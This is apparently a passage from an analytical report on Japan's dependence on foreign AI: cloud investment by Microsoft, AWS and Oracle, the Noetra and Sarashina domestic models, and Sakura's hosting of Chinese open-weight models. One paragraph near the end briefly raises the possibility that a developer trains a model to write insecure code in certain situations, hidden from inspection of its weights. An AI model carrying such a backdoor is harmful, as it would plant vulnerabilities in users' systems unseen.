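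Microsoft's investment could widen or narrow Japan's services deficit. If a hospital pays ¥100 million a year for AI that runs in Singapore, nearly all of that money leaves Japan. If Microsoft moves the work to Osaka, perhaps ¥40 million would go to Japanese power companies, builders and staff, and ¥60 million would leave. But the hospital may use much more AI once it is available locally. If its bill doubles to ¥200 million, ¥120 million would leave Japan, more than when the AI ran in Singapore, even though a larger share would stay in the country. Part of the money leaving Japan would pay for imported GPUs, which count as goods, so the official services figures would not include all of it.

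A larger deficit isn't necessarily bad for Japan. If the hospital's doctors save ¥300 million worth of time, paying ¥120 million abroad is a good bargain. The spending becomes a matter of economic security when it goes to something the hospital can no longer do without and can't get from another supplier. The deficit is at best a rough warning sign of such dependence, because it includes film subscriptions as well as the software that runs a hospital.

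### Other American investors

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has pledged to invest more in Japan than Microsoft has. In January 2024 it announced that it would invest ¥2.26 trillion between 2023 and 2027, or about ¥450 billion a year, compared with Microsoft's average of ¥400 billion. Oracle promised in April 2024 to spend more than $8 billion over ten years, or about a third as much per year as Microsoft. These comparisons are rough because the pledges cover different kinds of spending.

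Having several investors reduces the damage any one of them could do. If Microsoft raised its prices or withdrew, a Japanese company could switch to AWS or Oracle, which already have data centres running in Japan. Their spare capacity is limited, though, and would soon fill if too many customers moved at once. All three companies are American, as are the four foreign companies on the Government Cloud's list for fiscal 2026, so competition among them protects Japan more from high prices than from actions by the US government.

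### Noetra, Oracle Alloy and Sarashina

The Japanese government will also spend up to ¥1 trillion over five years on Noetra, a SoftBank-led project to build a domestic foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks). According to *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026), the government wants to rely less on American and Chinese AI and to make Japanese manufacturing more competitive. The project emphasizes "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines.

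The project will get ¥387.3 billion in fiscal 2026, nearly as much as Microsoft's average yearly spending under its pledge. If it receives the full ¥1 trillion, funding in the other four years will average about ¥153 billion. Chen reports that the later funding depends on progress. The government could therefore stop paying if the model disappoints, though it may find that hard after calling the project essential to the country's independence.

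Noetra could give Japan a model that no foreign government can withdraw. Japan would still depend on foreign chips, since the developers will presumably train the model on NVIDIA's GPUs. A model well behind the latest American ones could still be useful for some work, such as drafting the hospital's discharge letters. But a bank looking for vulnerabilities before attackers find them has much less room to use a weaker model, because its attackers may be using the best one available. For this kind of security work, Japan will probably depend on American models for some years, whether or not Noetra succeeds.

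SoftBank already sells a cloud service with a larger Japanese role than the April plan with Microsoft, though Oracle, an American company, supplies much of it. The service, Cloud PF Type A, uses Oracle Alloy, a version of Oracle's cloud that other companies can install and sell as their own. SoftBank (2025) said it would run the system in its own data centres in eastern and western Japan, with more than 200 Oracle services. The system combines Oracle's tool for managing encryption keys with one SoftBank developed.

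The eastern site opened in April 2026, the month of Smith's visit. At the end of June, SoftBank announced that it was adding AI services there based on its Japanese model Sarashina, according to クラウド Watch's *ソフトバンク、ソブリンクラウドサービス「Cloud PF Type A」で国産生成AI「Sarashina」を提供* (2026) ("SoftBank offers the Japanese AI Sarashina on its sovereign cloud"). SoftBank said the services include proofreading, report writing and programming help, and that customers can also build systems in which several AI agents work together. It planned to offer the cloud and Sarashina in western Japan from October, but it is unclear whether it met that date.

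SoftBank says it keeps control over data and operations in this arrangement. If so, Oracle can't close the hospital's account, as Microsoft could on Azure. Oracle could still stop sending updates or end SoftBank's right to sell the software. The system would then probably keep running for a while, but it would become less secure as new vulnerabilities appeared, and SoftBank would eventually have to replace it. Customers might therefore have months to move rather than minutes. Sarashina belongs to a SoftBank subsidiary, so it would still be available on whatever replaced Oracle's software.

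In the plan with Azure, SoftBank would supply GPUs and Microsoft would supply most of what customers see and use. SoftBank has good commercial reasons to sell both this and Cloud PF Type A, its service with Oracle. Customers who already use Microsoft's software can add SoftBank's GPUs, and those who worry more about being cut off can choose Cloud PF Type A. For Japan's continuity of supply, the arrangement with Oracle looks clearly better.

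### Chinese models on Sakura's machines

Sakura's AI Engine service lets customers send requests to models that Sakura runs itself, including some Chinese ones. The Chinese models are "open-weight", which means that their developers have published the numbers that make up the trained models. Sakura can download copies and run them in Japan without sending any requests to China. In February 2025 Japan's government warned ministries to be careful with DeepSeek's own chatbot, which stores its users' data on Chinese servers. Running a DeepSeek model at Sakura keeps users' data off those servers.

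On 14 October, Sakura announced that on 9 November it would stop offering Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (さくらのクラウド, 2026). It suggested that customers move to Moonshot's newer Kimi-K2.7-Code. It also planned to add models from two other Chinese families, DeepSeek and GLM, but had not set dates.

Moonshot could not have taken Kimi-K2.6 away from Sakura as Anthropic took Fable 5 away from its customers, because a developer cannot disable weights that someone has already downloaded. China's government could forbid Moonshot to publish its next model, but the old one would still run. A Chinese model on Sakura's machines is therefore safer from being cut off than an American model that customers can only rent, even if the American one also runs in Japan.

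Sakura's customers did lose Kimi-K2.6 in November, however, because Sakura retired it. Sakura gave them 26 days' notice, whereas providers should normally give a year's notice before ending a service on the Government Cloud. Sakura had offered the model only as a preview, so customers had little reason to expect it to last. But a domestic operator can also withdraw a model, for reasons as ordinary as wanting the GPUs for a newer one. A customer with its own copy could have moved it to another machine, though it would have needed a powerful one. If K2.6 has about a trillion parameters, like the first Kimi K2, it needs around 500 gigabytes of memory even when compressed, or at least four of the H200 GPUs that Sakura used in its test with Acompany.

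The harder problem is whether to trust the model. Chinese developers have to follow their government's rules on political content, so a ministry that asked Kimi for a briefing on Taiwan might get a slanted one. A developer could also train a model to write insecure code in certain situations, and examining the weights would not reliably reveal this. American models could have hidden flaws too, but Japan has more reason to worry about China. On 24 June, Katayama mentioned Chinese open-source products and said Japan would have to consider the risk of misuse.

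The hospital might draft its letters with an American model on Azure, and could reasonably keep an open-weight model, Chinese or otherwise, as a backup in case the American one became unavailable. A doctor reads every letter before it goes out, so any bias about Taiwan in the backup model would do little harm. The backup would need GPUs that didn't depend on the hospital's Azure account, and the doctors would have to test it on real cases beforehand. The hospital would have to pay for this every year and would probably never need it.
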